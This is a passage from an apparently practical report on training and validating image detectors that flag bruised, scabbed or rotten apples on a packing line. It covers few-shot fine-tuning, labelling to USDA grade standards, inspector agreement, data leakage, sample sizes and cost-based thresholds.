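Detectors trained on 50 photographs beat those trained on 5,000 rendered pictures by more than 20 points in both tests. Hutter-Mironovova credits training on a mix of the two with better robustness to the new setting, and three of the four detectors trained this way found more of the real fruit than the one trained on the 50 photographs alone. But none of them beat it on mAP. A newer detector, YOLO26, scored 80.4 on the real fruit after training on the same 50 photographs, a bigger gain than any number of rendered pictures produced.

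Doubling the number of photographs made the results on real fruit slightly worse. This could be chance, given single training runs and 100 test pictures. The detector could also have learned more about plastic and one particular background, since the extra pictures showed plastic fruit on that background. For the company, 50 pictures from each of two growers would probably be more useful than 100 from one.

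Generated images seem to help most when real ones are scarce. Wang and colleagues started with 320 labelled photographs and used a video generator to create 31,308 extra frames with varied light, viewpoint and ripeness. Adding these frames raised the average score of a model with ordinary starting weights from 58.9 to 63.8, but lowered the score of a model already trained on hundreds of thousands of real fruit images by 2.2 points.

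A simulator that renders lemons convincingly may not render bruises as well. The classes in Hutter-Mironovova's study were kinds of fruit, and the rendered textures were a weak point even for those.

### What a few labelled pictures add

Prabhakar and colleagues also fine-tuned their weed detectors on small numbers of labelled pictures from the new field. The table compares this with no retraining and with the better of the two unsupervised methods.

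| Trained on | Used on | No retraining | Unsupervised | 5 labelled pictures | 25 labelled pictures | All labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | Soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| Ground-level photographs | Soybean | 6.0 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 84.9 |
| Low drone pictures | Soybean | 4.1 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 62.9 | 75.4 |
| Soybean | Cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 35.1 |
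| Ground-level photographs | Cotton | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 43.2 |
| Low drone pictures | Cotton | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 41.3 |

On soybean, training with five labelled images improved the detector more than either unsupervised method did. With 25 labelled images, the detector first trained on cotton scored slightly above the 76.8 reached by a detector trained only on the full soybean dataset.

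Retraining with 25 pictures barely helped on cotton. Even a detector trained on the full cotton collection scored only 37.4, so the task was harder from the start. A company can't tell in advance whether 25 pictures will be enough for its own site, as the soybean results suggest, or will help so little that it might give up on retraining, as on cotton. The sensible course is to label pictures in small batches and plot the score after each batch.

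A detector's starting weights matter most when labels are scarce. With five soybean pictures, the detector first trained on cotton scored about 26 points higher than the one first trained on ground-level photographs, but with all the pictures they tied. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with fruit. After fine-tuning on one labelled picture of apples at night, their model scored 45.0 points higher than the same network with ordinary starting weights. With full training sets, the advantage ranged from 1.5 to 5.5 points across five datasets. If the company can label only a few dozen pictures, it would do well to start from a detector already trained on fruit, ideally damaged fruit.

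The choice of pictures to label also matters. The score of 37.2 in the third row is an average over five random choices of five pictures, with a standard deviation of 15.3, so an unlucky choice could easily make a workable method look useless.

### Ten examples per class

Competitions show how much good engineering can achieve with few labels. Roboflow's *Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) describes a contest on 20 specialised image collections, including defects and X-rays. Teams received ten examples per class and written labelling instructions. In the main track, they could use any existing model, any other training data and any fine-tuning method.

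The Korean company Superb AI won with an average of 53.9 mAP. Its chief executive, Kim (2026), reports in *Superb AI’s ZERO Takes 1st Place in the CVPR 2026 Foundational Few-Shot* that the runner-up scored 51.6, the best entry of 2025 scored 50.1 and the organisers' GroundingDINO baseline scored 33.3. Better methods therefore added about 20 points to the baseline with the same labels. The winning score is close to the 54.9 that YOLOv8n averaged after full training on Roboflow100-VL, although that average covers 100 collections instead of 20.

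Superb AI's system combines text, example pictures and surrounding context, then uses a small extra classifier to check each detection. The winner of NTIRE 2026 also added a model to recheck classes. With so few labels, locating an object seems to be easier than classifying it.

The winners' methods include some details that a packing house could copy, or should avoid:

- In the NTIRE contests, "ten examples" means ten labelled objects, and the same pictures may contain others without labels. MoveFree, the winning team in 2025, noticed that training then punished its detector for finding the unlabelled ones. It had the detector add its own boxes to the training pictures as it went along. The company can avoid the problem by labelling every bruise in each picture it uses.
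- The 2026 winner cut out the labelled objects, flipped, rotated and resized them, and pasted them into other places. It also turned some of them grey, which would be a bad idea for bruises because it removes the brown.

Collecting ten examples of a rare defect can take a long time. If one apple in 1,000 has scab, about 10,000 apples must go past to find ten with scab. Workers on the company's line already pull damaged apples off the conveyor, so the company can collect these from the reject bin. It can then photograph them on the rollers so that the detector can't use the background to identify defects.

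### How much of the network to retrain

Retraining only the head is quick and leaves the backbone unchanged, but it can fail badly. When Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues retrained only the head of their leaf classifiers, the average macro F1 in the orchard was 0.41, compared with 0.58 without retraining, and ten of the 14 classifiers got worse. The classifiers may have needed more than their 15 passes through the data, because the head had to learn a new set of four classes. Retraining the last layers as well gave an average of 0.67, and retraining all the layers gave 0.72.

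Gandhi and Gandhi (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a small YOLOv8 detector on six kinds of fruit. Retraining earlier layers can help because a new head can't recover surface detail that frozen layers have discarded. The detector scored 67.5 mAP at an IoU of 0.5 when they retrained only the head, 75.2 when they also retrained some of the layers before it, and 77.3 when they retrained more of them.

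Retraining more layers doesn't always help, because more adjustable weights make it easier to memorise a small training set. Five of the 14 leaf classifiers did best when only their last layers and head were retrained. MobileNetV2 scored 0.90 that way and 0.60 with all its layers retrained. The company should try two or three retraining depths and choose between them using labelled pictures that aren't in the final test.

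### Using features without any retraining

Large general-purpose networks may already separate the objects a company cares about, in which case a simple calculation can take the place of training. Gonzalez-Hernandez, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Frozen Vision Representations for Training-Free Few-Shot Pineapple Detection*, built a detector this way for drone pictures of pineapple fields:

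1. DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels, divides each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and gives a list of numbers for each patch.
2. Software compares the average numbers for patches inside the labelled boxes with the average for the background. The difference gives a direction that separates pineapple from leaves, after a correction for numbers that vary a lot in both.
3. Every patch of a new picture gets a score for how far it lies in that direction, and a threshold chosen for that picture selects the pineapple patches.
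4. The software joins neighbouring patches and uses the sizes of the labelled boxes to draw new ones.

The detector's F1 score was 0.35 with one labelled picture, 0.53 with four and 0.57 with 40, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. Most of the gain came from the first four pictures, which contained about 20 boxes. The better of two other detectors that accept example pictures rose only from 0.32 to 0.37. Preparing the detector took between 0.2 and 9 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a packing house could repeat it for every lot.

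On orchard apples, however, the method scored 0.44 with 20 labelled pictures, while the best rival scored 0.77. The apples were often hidden behind leaves, and the labels marked their full outline, including the hidden part. The method works best on objects of similar size that each cover several patches, but bruises are small and vary in size. If the company's whole frame covers 1.2 metres of belt, each patch is 37.5 mm wide and a 4 mm spot of rot covers about a tenth of that width. On a close crop of a single 80 mm apple, the same spot is 1.6 patches wide, so cropping is at least worth trying.

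### Learning from sound fruit alone

Anomaly detection needs no pictures of damage for training. A common design stores the features of many image patches from sound apples. For each patch of a new apple, it finds the most similar stored patch and measures the distance between their features. The largest distance is the apple's anomaly score, and engineers set the threshold so that only a small share of sound apples score above it.

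This suits a packing line because sound apples are plentiful, while some defects are so rare that the company may never collect enough examples to train a class for each. Mould that nobody has photographed before could still be far from every stored patch.

The main drawback is false alarms. In a lot of 4,000 apples, 40 of them bruised, if 2% of the sound apples score above the threshold, the system will flag about 79 of them. The stored patches must include stems, calyxes and russet, or the system will flag those too. It also can't identify the type of defect, so it isn't useful on its own to a buyer who accepts scab but rejects rot.

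Domain shift is easier to notice in a system that compares apples with stored features than in a detector. New lamps move every apple's features away from the stored ones, and the line may suddenly reject half the lot. That is expensive, but staff would notice it within minutes. When the warehouse detector passes bruised apples as "fruit", nothing on the line looks unusual.

A system trained only on sound fruit still requires some labelling. Somebody has to check every apple that goes into the stored set, because if a few bruised ones slip in, similar bruises will have a close match and pass inspection. A faint bruise may also fall within the normal variation of sound skin. To find out how often that happens, the company needs to test the system on apples known to be damaged, even though it didn't need them for training.

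### Forgetting the old task

Fine-tuning on apples can make a detector worse at finding cartons. The new training pictures don't penalise mistakes on cartons, so fine-tuning makes weight changes that help the detector find bruises even if they ruin a feature it used to recognise cartons. Researchers call a severe decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Gandhi and Gandhi report that fine-tuning their detector on fruit hardly reduced its accuracy on COCO, where it scored 36.7 at all three depths of fine-tuning. But they measured this with a merged model that kept the original COCO head beside the new fruit head. If the COCO head had been using the fine-tuned layers, its score would almost certainly have changed a little. The identical scores suggest that it was still using the original layers, so this is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserves accuracy on COCO.

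In a more informative test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their fruit model on the full training set of one collection at a time, then tested it on all seven of their test sets. Scores on the chosen collection rose by between 1.9 and 21.3 points, while the average over the other six fell by only 0.4 to 4.6 points. The largest single drop was 14.0 points, on greenhouse tomatoes after fine-tuning on apples at night. Fine-tuning sometimes improved scores on other collections. For example, training on daylight apples raised the score on night-time apples by 8.3 points.

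All of those collections are for finding fruit, so training on a new one partly reinforced what the detector had already learned. Detecting cartons and detecting bruises have less in common. For a move from one to the other, a better guide is probably Bui and colleagues' detectors, which became worse at detecting everyday objects after fine-tuning on a narrow list of objects.

The company can easily avoid forgetting at the warehouse by keeping two sets of weights, the original for the warehouse and the fine-tuned for the packing line.

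The packing line is the harder case because if the company retrains its grader on each new variety, the grader may be worse at the first variety by the time that variety returns next season. A common remedy is to mix labelled pictures from earlier lots into each round of training, but somebody must first check the labels against the current buyer's rules.

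## Validating the detector on labelled produce

Retraining gives the company a grader that flags damaged apples. Before using it to select apples for premium boxes, the company should compare the grader's results with inspectors' judgments on apples not used in training. This comparison requires a precise definition of damage and a lot of apples.

### Turning a grade standard into labels

The US Department of Agriculture's voluntary *United States Standards for Grades of Apples* (2019) sorts defects into three levels, called injury, damage and serious damage. For bruises, US Extra Fancy apples must be free from injury, US Fancy and US No. 1 apples from damage, and US Utility apples from serious damage. The table shows some of the limits for an apple 3 inches (76 mm) across. Larger apples may have proportionally larger defects.

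| Defect | Injury | Damage | Serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise, width | over 15.9 mm | over 22.2 mm | over 28.6 mm |
| Bruise, depth | over 3.2 mm | over 4.8 mm | over 9.5 mm |
| Brown surface discoloration, width | over 6.4 mm | over 12.7 mm | over 19.1 mm |
| Scab, all spots combined | Extra Fancy allows none | over 6.4 mm | over 19.1 mm |

A shallow bruise 18 mm across disqualifies an apple from Extra Fancy but not from Fancy. On the company's downscaled frames, the bruise-width limits for the two grades are about 8.5 and 11.8 pixels, so an error of two pixels can change the grade.

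The scab limits refer to a circle with the same area as all the spots combined. The Fancy limit, a circle 6.4 mm across, covers about 32 square millimetres. Four spots 3 mm across cover 28, so the apple can still be Fancy, but a fifth brings the total to 35, which is over the limit. A detector that draws a separate box around each spot can't apply this rule unless other software adds up the spots' areas, including those on the far side of the apple.

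Inspectors should record the type and size of each defect, and a simple program should use these records to label each apple "accept" or "reject". If a new buyer wants Extra Fancy apples instead of Fancy, the company can change the program's rule and recalculate every label without inspecting the apples again.

After the company has photographed the apples, an inspector has to cut some of them to assign these labels, because a camera can't measure the depth of a bruise. The grader also needs to know which variety is on the line, because smooth, net-like russeting over more than 15% of the surface counts as damage on most varieties but never on a Fuji.

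A sensitive camera can also detect bruises that inspectors would disregard. USDA's *Shipping Point and Market Inspection Instructions for Apples* (2005) tells inspectors to disregard small bruises from normal handling unless there are very many, and not to hold fruit at angles to the light to search for bruising. If the company lights its apples from the side and the grader flags every faint dent, many of those flags will be wrong under the standard, even though the bruises are real.

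The standard also sets tolerances for the whole lot. For the three higher grades, up to 10% of the apples may fall short of the grade. Within that 10%, no more than 5% of the lot may have serious damage, and no more than 1% may have decay or internal breakdown. A lot with 2% bruised apples could be sold as US Fancy without sorting if it met the other requirements, though rot is much more likely to keep a lot out of the grade.

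Suppose 3% of a lot is rotten and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the sound apples. To reduce rot to 1% of the remaining apples, it has to find about 69% of the rotten ones. Many buyers will want better than that, but the calculation gives the company a minimum detection rate based on the standard rather than on a supplier's brochure.

### How often inspectors agree

Two inspectors can apply the same standard and reject different apples. Suppose they grade the same 1,000 apples. They reject the same 20, each rejects another 15 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 950. They agree on 97%.

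The two inspectors each rejected 35 apples, but only 20 of those were the same. If a detector copied one inspector perfectly and the company tested it against the other's labels, its recall and precision would both be 57%. The company might then spend months trying to improve the detector when the main problem was the labels.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement that allows for chance. *Tomato Multi-Angle Multi-Pose Dataset for Fine-Grained Phenotyping* (2025) defines it as

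kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two inspectors who each rejected 3.5% of the apples at random would agree 93.2% of the time. Observed agreement was 97.0%, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56.

*Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), which introduces a collection of plant images, warns that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. It reports Gwet's AC1 to avoid this problem. The two inspectors have an AC1 of 0.97, but the low kappa is the more useful warning on a packing line because they disagree on 30 of the 50 apples that at least one of them rejected. The company should report that count next to whichever statistic it uses.

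How often labellers agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In the tomato study, five experts labelled 295 images and reached what the paper calls almost perfect agreement. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), three dermatologists checked a collection of skin images for several kinds of problem. Their agreement was about 0.90 (kappa) on whether two images were near-duplicates, but only about 0.42 (Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure) on whether an image had the wrong label. Judging whether a brown mark is scab or russet is probably closer to checking a label than to spotting near-duplicates. The two people who marked apple defects for Wang and Musha also often disagreed.

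Packing-house studies also give reason for caution. *Quality evaluations should not be taken for granted* reports that workers in a strawberry-plant packing shed varied considerably in how accurately they kept or rejected plants. Good Fruit Grower's *Improving Fruit Sorting Accuracy* (2007), which describes work with three Chilean apple packers, advises companies to first make sure their managers agree on which fruit meets the criteria.

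Inspectors are less accurate when they are tired or when defects are rare. *Comparison of Instrumental and Manual Inspection of Clingstone Peaches* (Slaughter, Crisosto and colleagues, 2006) reviews earlier experiments. In one, inspectors who took a five-minute break every half hour kept a sorting accuracy of 85% all day, compared with 60% for those who took ten minutes every two hours. In others, inspectors became less accurate as defects became rarer, and their detection rate fell by 3% for each extra type of defect they had to look for. The company's labelling sessions should therefore be short, and each inspector could look for a few types of defect at a time.

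Slaughter and colleagues tested 13,140 peaches and found that instruments measuring colour and firmness agreed with official inspectors on 83% of them. Inspector error could explain some of the disagreement. The study mainly compared instruments with inspectors, so it doesn't show how often two inspectors would have agreed.

In *Performance of Human Experts Grading Pot Roses in a Commercial Environment*, three experts graded more than 2,800 Danish pot roses in their normal working conditions, and five more graded 300 of the same plants. The company could use a similar design, with two inspectors grading every test apple and the whole team grading 300 of them. Some apples could be graded twice to measure how often an inspector grades the same apple differently. A senior inspector could settle disputed grades using callipers and a knife.

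Many disputes will involve apples close to a limit. *Real-Time Grading of Defect Apples Using Semantic Segmentation* tested its grader on 194 supermarket apples in three grades and attributes errors to defect areas near the boundary between two grades. Such apples will still come down the line, so the company could keep them in the test total and also report them separately.

### Splitting the pictures by lot

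Testers normally divide labelled pictures into a training set, a smaller set for choosing settings such as the threshold, and a test set for the final score. Assigning each picture at random is the simplest method, but it can badly inflate the score when the pictures come from a packing line.

If an apple rolls past the camera for 30 frames, a random split will almost certainly put some of its frames in the training set and others in the test set. The network can then recognise the apple instead of the bruise. Keeping all frames of one apple together fixes only part of the problem, because apples from the same lot share a variety, a grower, a level of ripeness and often a cause of damage. A badly adjusted bin tipper, for example, might leave the same crescent-shaped bruise on a hundred apples in one morning. Splitting up an apple's frames or a lot's apples causes leakage, which means the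 test set contains information that would not be available for a new lot.

Suppose 60% of the test pictures have a near-duplicate in the training set. If the grader is right on 98% of those and 80% of the others, its test accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% = 90.8%. On a new lot, with no near-duplicates in the training set, the company should expect about 80%.

The test in *Poultry Perfection* could have this problem. Einsiedel, Vita and colleagues filmed chicken products on a factory belt on three production days, for between half an hour and an hour each day, and trained detectors to tell good products from imperfect ones. They report using 1,632 images for training and 408 for validation, but don't mention keeping the days separate. The best detector scored 93.6 mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds. If the 2,040 images were spread evenly over the filming, neighbouring images would be only about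 three to five seconds apart, with the same lamps and the same batch of meat. The score may be a fair estimate for more images from those three days, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a fourth day.

Leakage inflates scores more on some datasets than on others, so the company should measure the effect on its own pictures. It can train one grader with a random split and another with a split by lot, using the same number of pictures, and compare the scores. It can also search for pairs of very similar pictures on opposite sides of the split. The high agreement on near-duplicates in *CleanPatrick* suggests that people can check these pairs reliably.

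The test pictures should differ from the training pictures in the same ways that future pictures will. If the company will receive fruit from new growers, it should train on fruit from some growers and test on fruit from others. The same applies to varieties, seasons and cameras. If it has only a few growers, it can hold out each one in turn and retrain for each test. These groups often overlap. If all the Granny Smith apples come from one grower, a poor score on them could be due to the variety, the orchard or both. A company with pictures from a single autumn can't test how the grader will do next year, however carefully it divides them.

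The company should then report the results for each group, because an average can hide a serious failure.

| Variety | Defective apples | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gala | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Fuji | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Granny Smith | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 300 | 261 | 87% |

An overall recall of 87% might be acceptable, but the grader finds only 60% of the defective Granny Smiths. The sample has 50 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 72%. It is still entirely below 87%, which leaves little doubt that the grader does worse on Granny Smiths.

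### How many apples a test needs

The company can be 95% confident that the grader misses no more than 1% of defective apples if the grader finds all 299 in a random sample of defective apples. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of finding all n defective apples in a sample would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299.

If 2% of apples are defective, collecting 299 defective apples requires a random sample of about 15,000 (299 ÷ 0.02). An inspector grading ten a minute would need about 25 hours. The test is also hard to pass, because a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. A grader with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through all 299 without a miss only about 22% of the time. Most companies will probably settle for a less demanding target. If the grader finds 270 of 300 defective apples, the 95% interval for recall is about 86% to 93%.

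Small tests, such as the peach-leaf study's test on 37 leaves in the previous section, can't support claims of this kind. Official inspections don't produce enough defective fruit either. As a general rule, USDA asks inspectors to examine at least 1% of a lot, and at least 40 apples from each large package if the lot is stationary. For a lot of 1,000 large cartons, that means 40 apples from each of 10 cartons, or 400 apples, of which about eight would be defective. This sample is reasonable for deciding whether to accept the lot, but eight defective apples are too few to estimate recall with much precision.

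Taking defective apples from the reject bin is much faster than random sampling. But the bin contains only damage that somebody noticed, so recall measured on those apples will probably overstate recall on all defective apples. The company could use the bin to collect rare defects, and a random sample to check for damage that people tend to miss. A random sample of 1,000 apples would also include about 980 sound ones, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

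All of these figures assume that each apple is an independent test. Apples from one lot are not, because a grader that misses one faint bruise on a dark red variety is likely to miss others like it. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (defective apples per lot − 1) × correlation within a lot

The correlation is 0 if apples from the same lot are no more alike than apples from different lots, and 1 if the grader gets either all or none of a lot's defective apples right. With 20 defective apples per lot and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 300 defective apples from 15 lots then give as much information as 300 ÷ 2.9, or about 103, independent apples. The interval for a recall of 90% widens to about 83% to 94%.

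Sampling more lots helps much more than sampling more apples per lot. Five defective apples from each of 60 lots give about as much information as 214 independent apples. Labelling the same number of apples from only 15 lots gives about half as much, and the company could never get beyond the equivalent of 150 independent apples, however many it took from each lot. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1, and the company should estimate the real value from its first results.

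### Why most rejected apples may be sound

When defects are rare, a grader with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate can reject more sound apples than defective ones. In a lot of 10,000 apples of which 200 are defective, it rejects 180 of the defective apples and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 27% of the 670 rejected apples are defective. The table shows results for the same grader on lots with different shares of defects.

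| Defective before sorting | Rejected apples that are defective | Accepted apples that are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.05% |

Developers often test on about equal numbers of sound and damaged fruit, as in the top row, but a precision of 95% on such a test is almost useless for predicting precision on a normal day on the line. The company can calculate the precision it should expect from the recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of defects in its own lots, as in the earlier example of label shift.

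The same calculation helps in assessing suppliers' claims. *Apple quality sorting based on deep learning* (2025), from the Dutch sorting-machine maker Greefa, describes a company test in which two inspectors selected 1,400 Kanzi apples to represent possible defects. The system had a sensitivity (recall) above 94% and a specificity above 99%, so it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of sound apples. With exactly 94% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 66% of the apples it rejected from a lot with 2% defects would be defective. That is much better than 27%, but the test could overstate the system's performance if the inspectors mostly chose clear examples.

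### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens to the rejected apples and what a missed one costs. In the earlier test of a bruise detector on 1,000 apples, 50 of them defective, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 caught 20 more defective apples but also rejected 180 more sound ones. The lower threshold saves money if a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false rejection. If the company loses 20 cents on each sound apple it sends to the juice plant, 0.2 is the better choice only when a damaged apple in a premium box costs it more than $1.80 on average, including complaints and refused deliveries.

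The better threshold depends on how many apples in the lot are defective. If only 1% are, the lower threshold prevents four misses per 1,000 apples but rejects about 188 more sound ones, so it is worth using only if a miss costs more than about 47 times as much as a false rejection. A company that keeps one threshold all season will therefore reject too much sound fruit from its best growers or let through too much damaged fruit from its worst.

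Piovano, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scenario Decision Framework for AI Model Selection in Food Visual Inspection*, used costs to choose between whole detectors. They trained three YOLO models and Faster R-CNN to sort crackers on a conveyor into normal, cracked and over-baked, then calculated the cost of errors in a batch:

cost = (good crackers rejected × cost of each) + (cracked ones missed × cost of each) + (over-baked ones missed × cost of each) + (hours lost × cost per hour)

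The last term applies when the detector is too slow for the production line. The researchers set error costs for three hypothetical businesses. A mass-market bakery loses €0.01 for each good cracker rejected, €0.10 for each missed crack and €1 for each missed over-baked cracker. In the same order, the costs are €0.05, €1 and €5 for a premium brand, and €0.02, €0.25 and €2 for a small producer. The mAP scores in the table are averages over IoU thresholds.

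| Detector | mAP | Over-baked crackers called normal | Mass-market | Premium | Small producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 94.7 | 29% | €3,214 | €3,898 | €977 |
| YOLOv8 | 94.5 | 26% | €2,810 | €3,446 | €866 |
| YOLOv11 | 94.9 | 26% | €2,698 | slightly above YOLOv8 | €871 |
| Faster R-CNN | 70.1 | 35% | €3,894 | highest | €1,200 |

YOLOv8 had the lowest mAP of the YOLO models but was the cheapest for two of the three businesses. In the mass-market bakery, YOLOv11 was cheaper only because YOLOv8 was too slow for a line running at 50 frames a second, which added about €133 per batch. All three YOLO models had an mAP of around 95 but passed more than a quarter of the over-baked crackers as normal. This is the study's most useful result for an apple packer because over-baking, like bruising, mainly changes colour and texture.

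The rankings are not reliable. The test set had only 40 images, so a difference of €5 between YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 means very little, and the costs are assumptions, as Piovano and colleagues make clear. In one run, the same YOLO models also had a recall of 86% to 90% on over-baked crackers, which is hard to reconcile with 26% to 29% of those crackers being called normal. This gap is unexplained, though different thresholds might account for it. A buyer should ask which threshold a supplier's figures refer to, and insist on seeing errors at the one the line will use.

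The figures in the table come from a version of the dataset with skewed and blurred images. The YOLO models scored within half a point of their results on the ordinary version, while Faster R-CNN scored 4.6 points lower. This doesn't show that the YOLO models can cope with unexpected blur, because their training images had been skewed and blurred too. Piovano and colleagues say that it isn't a pure test of robustness. To find out how a grader would do with a dirty lens, the company would have to train it on clean pictures and blur only the test pictures.

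### Running alongside the inspectors

Piovano and colleagues recommend testing a detector in shadow mode before letting it reject anything automatically. The detector records its decision on each item while people sort as usual, so its mistakes don't affect the sorting. The inspectors on the apple line shouldn't see the detector's decisions, or they may start to copy them.

Suppose the detector and the sorters both check the same 10,000 apples. Another inspector re-examines every apple that either of them rejected, without knowing which one rejected it, and confirms 200 as defective. Both had rejected 150 of these, the detector alone 30, and the sorters alone 20. The detector found 180 of the 200, so its recall appears to be 90%.

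But both the people and the detector may have missed some defective apples. Suppose both accepted 9,370 apples, and the inspector finds two defective in a random sample of 1,000 of them. That suggests about 19 defective apples among the 9,370, which lowers the detector's recall to 180 ÷ 219, or 82%. Because this estimate rests on only two apples, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The company should therefore keep checking accepted apples throughout the trial. If it re-examined only the apples on which people and detector disagreed, it would never discover the damage that both tend to miss.

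The trial should cover many lots, preferably including some bad ones. A week of clean fruit from one good grower would contain few defects, so the record would show misleadingly few problems.

### Pass criteria and rechecks

The company should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempting to lower the target, drop an awkward variety or try one more threshold on the same test apples. For this packing line, the criteria might be:

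- **Rot:** the lower end of the 95% interval for recall is at least 69%, the minimum for bringing a lot with 3% rot within the US tolerance.
- **Bruises and scab:** recall is at least 85% overall and at least 75% for every variety, using the buyer's size limits.
- **Sound fruit:** the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every variety.
- **Evidence:** the test includes at least 40 lots from growers whose fruit played no part in training, with the threshold fixed in advance.
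- **Speed:** the grader keeps up with the line at its fastest setting.

The numbers are examples, and a company with different costs would choose different ones. Using the lower end of the interval for rot makes the detector less likely to pass a small test by luck. It also gives the company a reason to collect more apples when a result is uncertain.

A pass applies only to the conditions tested. The company should repeat part of the test when it introduces a new variety, at the start of each season, and after any change to the lamps, camera, software or buyer's rules. Between these repeats, tests without labels can give an early warning, but they can't replace the labelled test.

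A recheck can be much smaller than the original test if it only has to catch a large drop in the detection rate. Suppose the grader must find 90% of defects and the company tries it on 60 defective apples of a new variety. If the grader finds 45, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 63% to 84%, so it has clearly failed. If it finds 52, the interval is about 76% to 93%, which includes the 90% target, so the company needs to test more defective apples before it can decide.

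New lamps are easier to check because the company can compare the grader's decisions on the same apples under the old and new lamps, as in the dimming test. It should do this within a few hours, before the bruises darken. The company may not need new photographs for a new buyer if inspectors recorded the size of every defect the first time.

The written record should also state the limits of the evidence. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, calls on organisations to document the limits on how well a system generalises beyond the conditions it was developed in. This company's record might state that the grader passed validation on Gala and Fuji apples from six growers in one autumn, under the current lamps, but failed on Granny Smith, which people will continue to sort.

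Suppliers are often less careful. Greefa says its method works regardless of apple variety, but the test it describes used only Kanzi apples. The claim may be true, but a buyer who packs russeted apples should ask for a test on those before relying on it.
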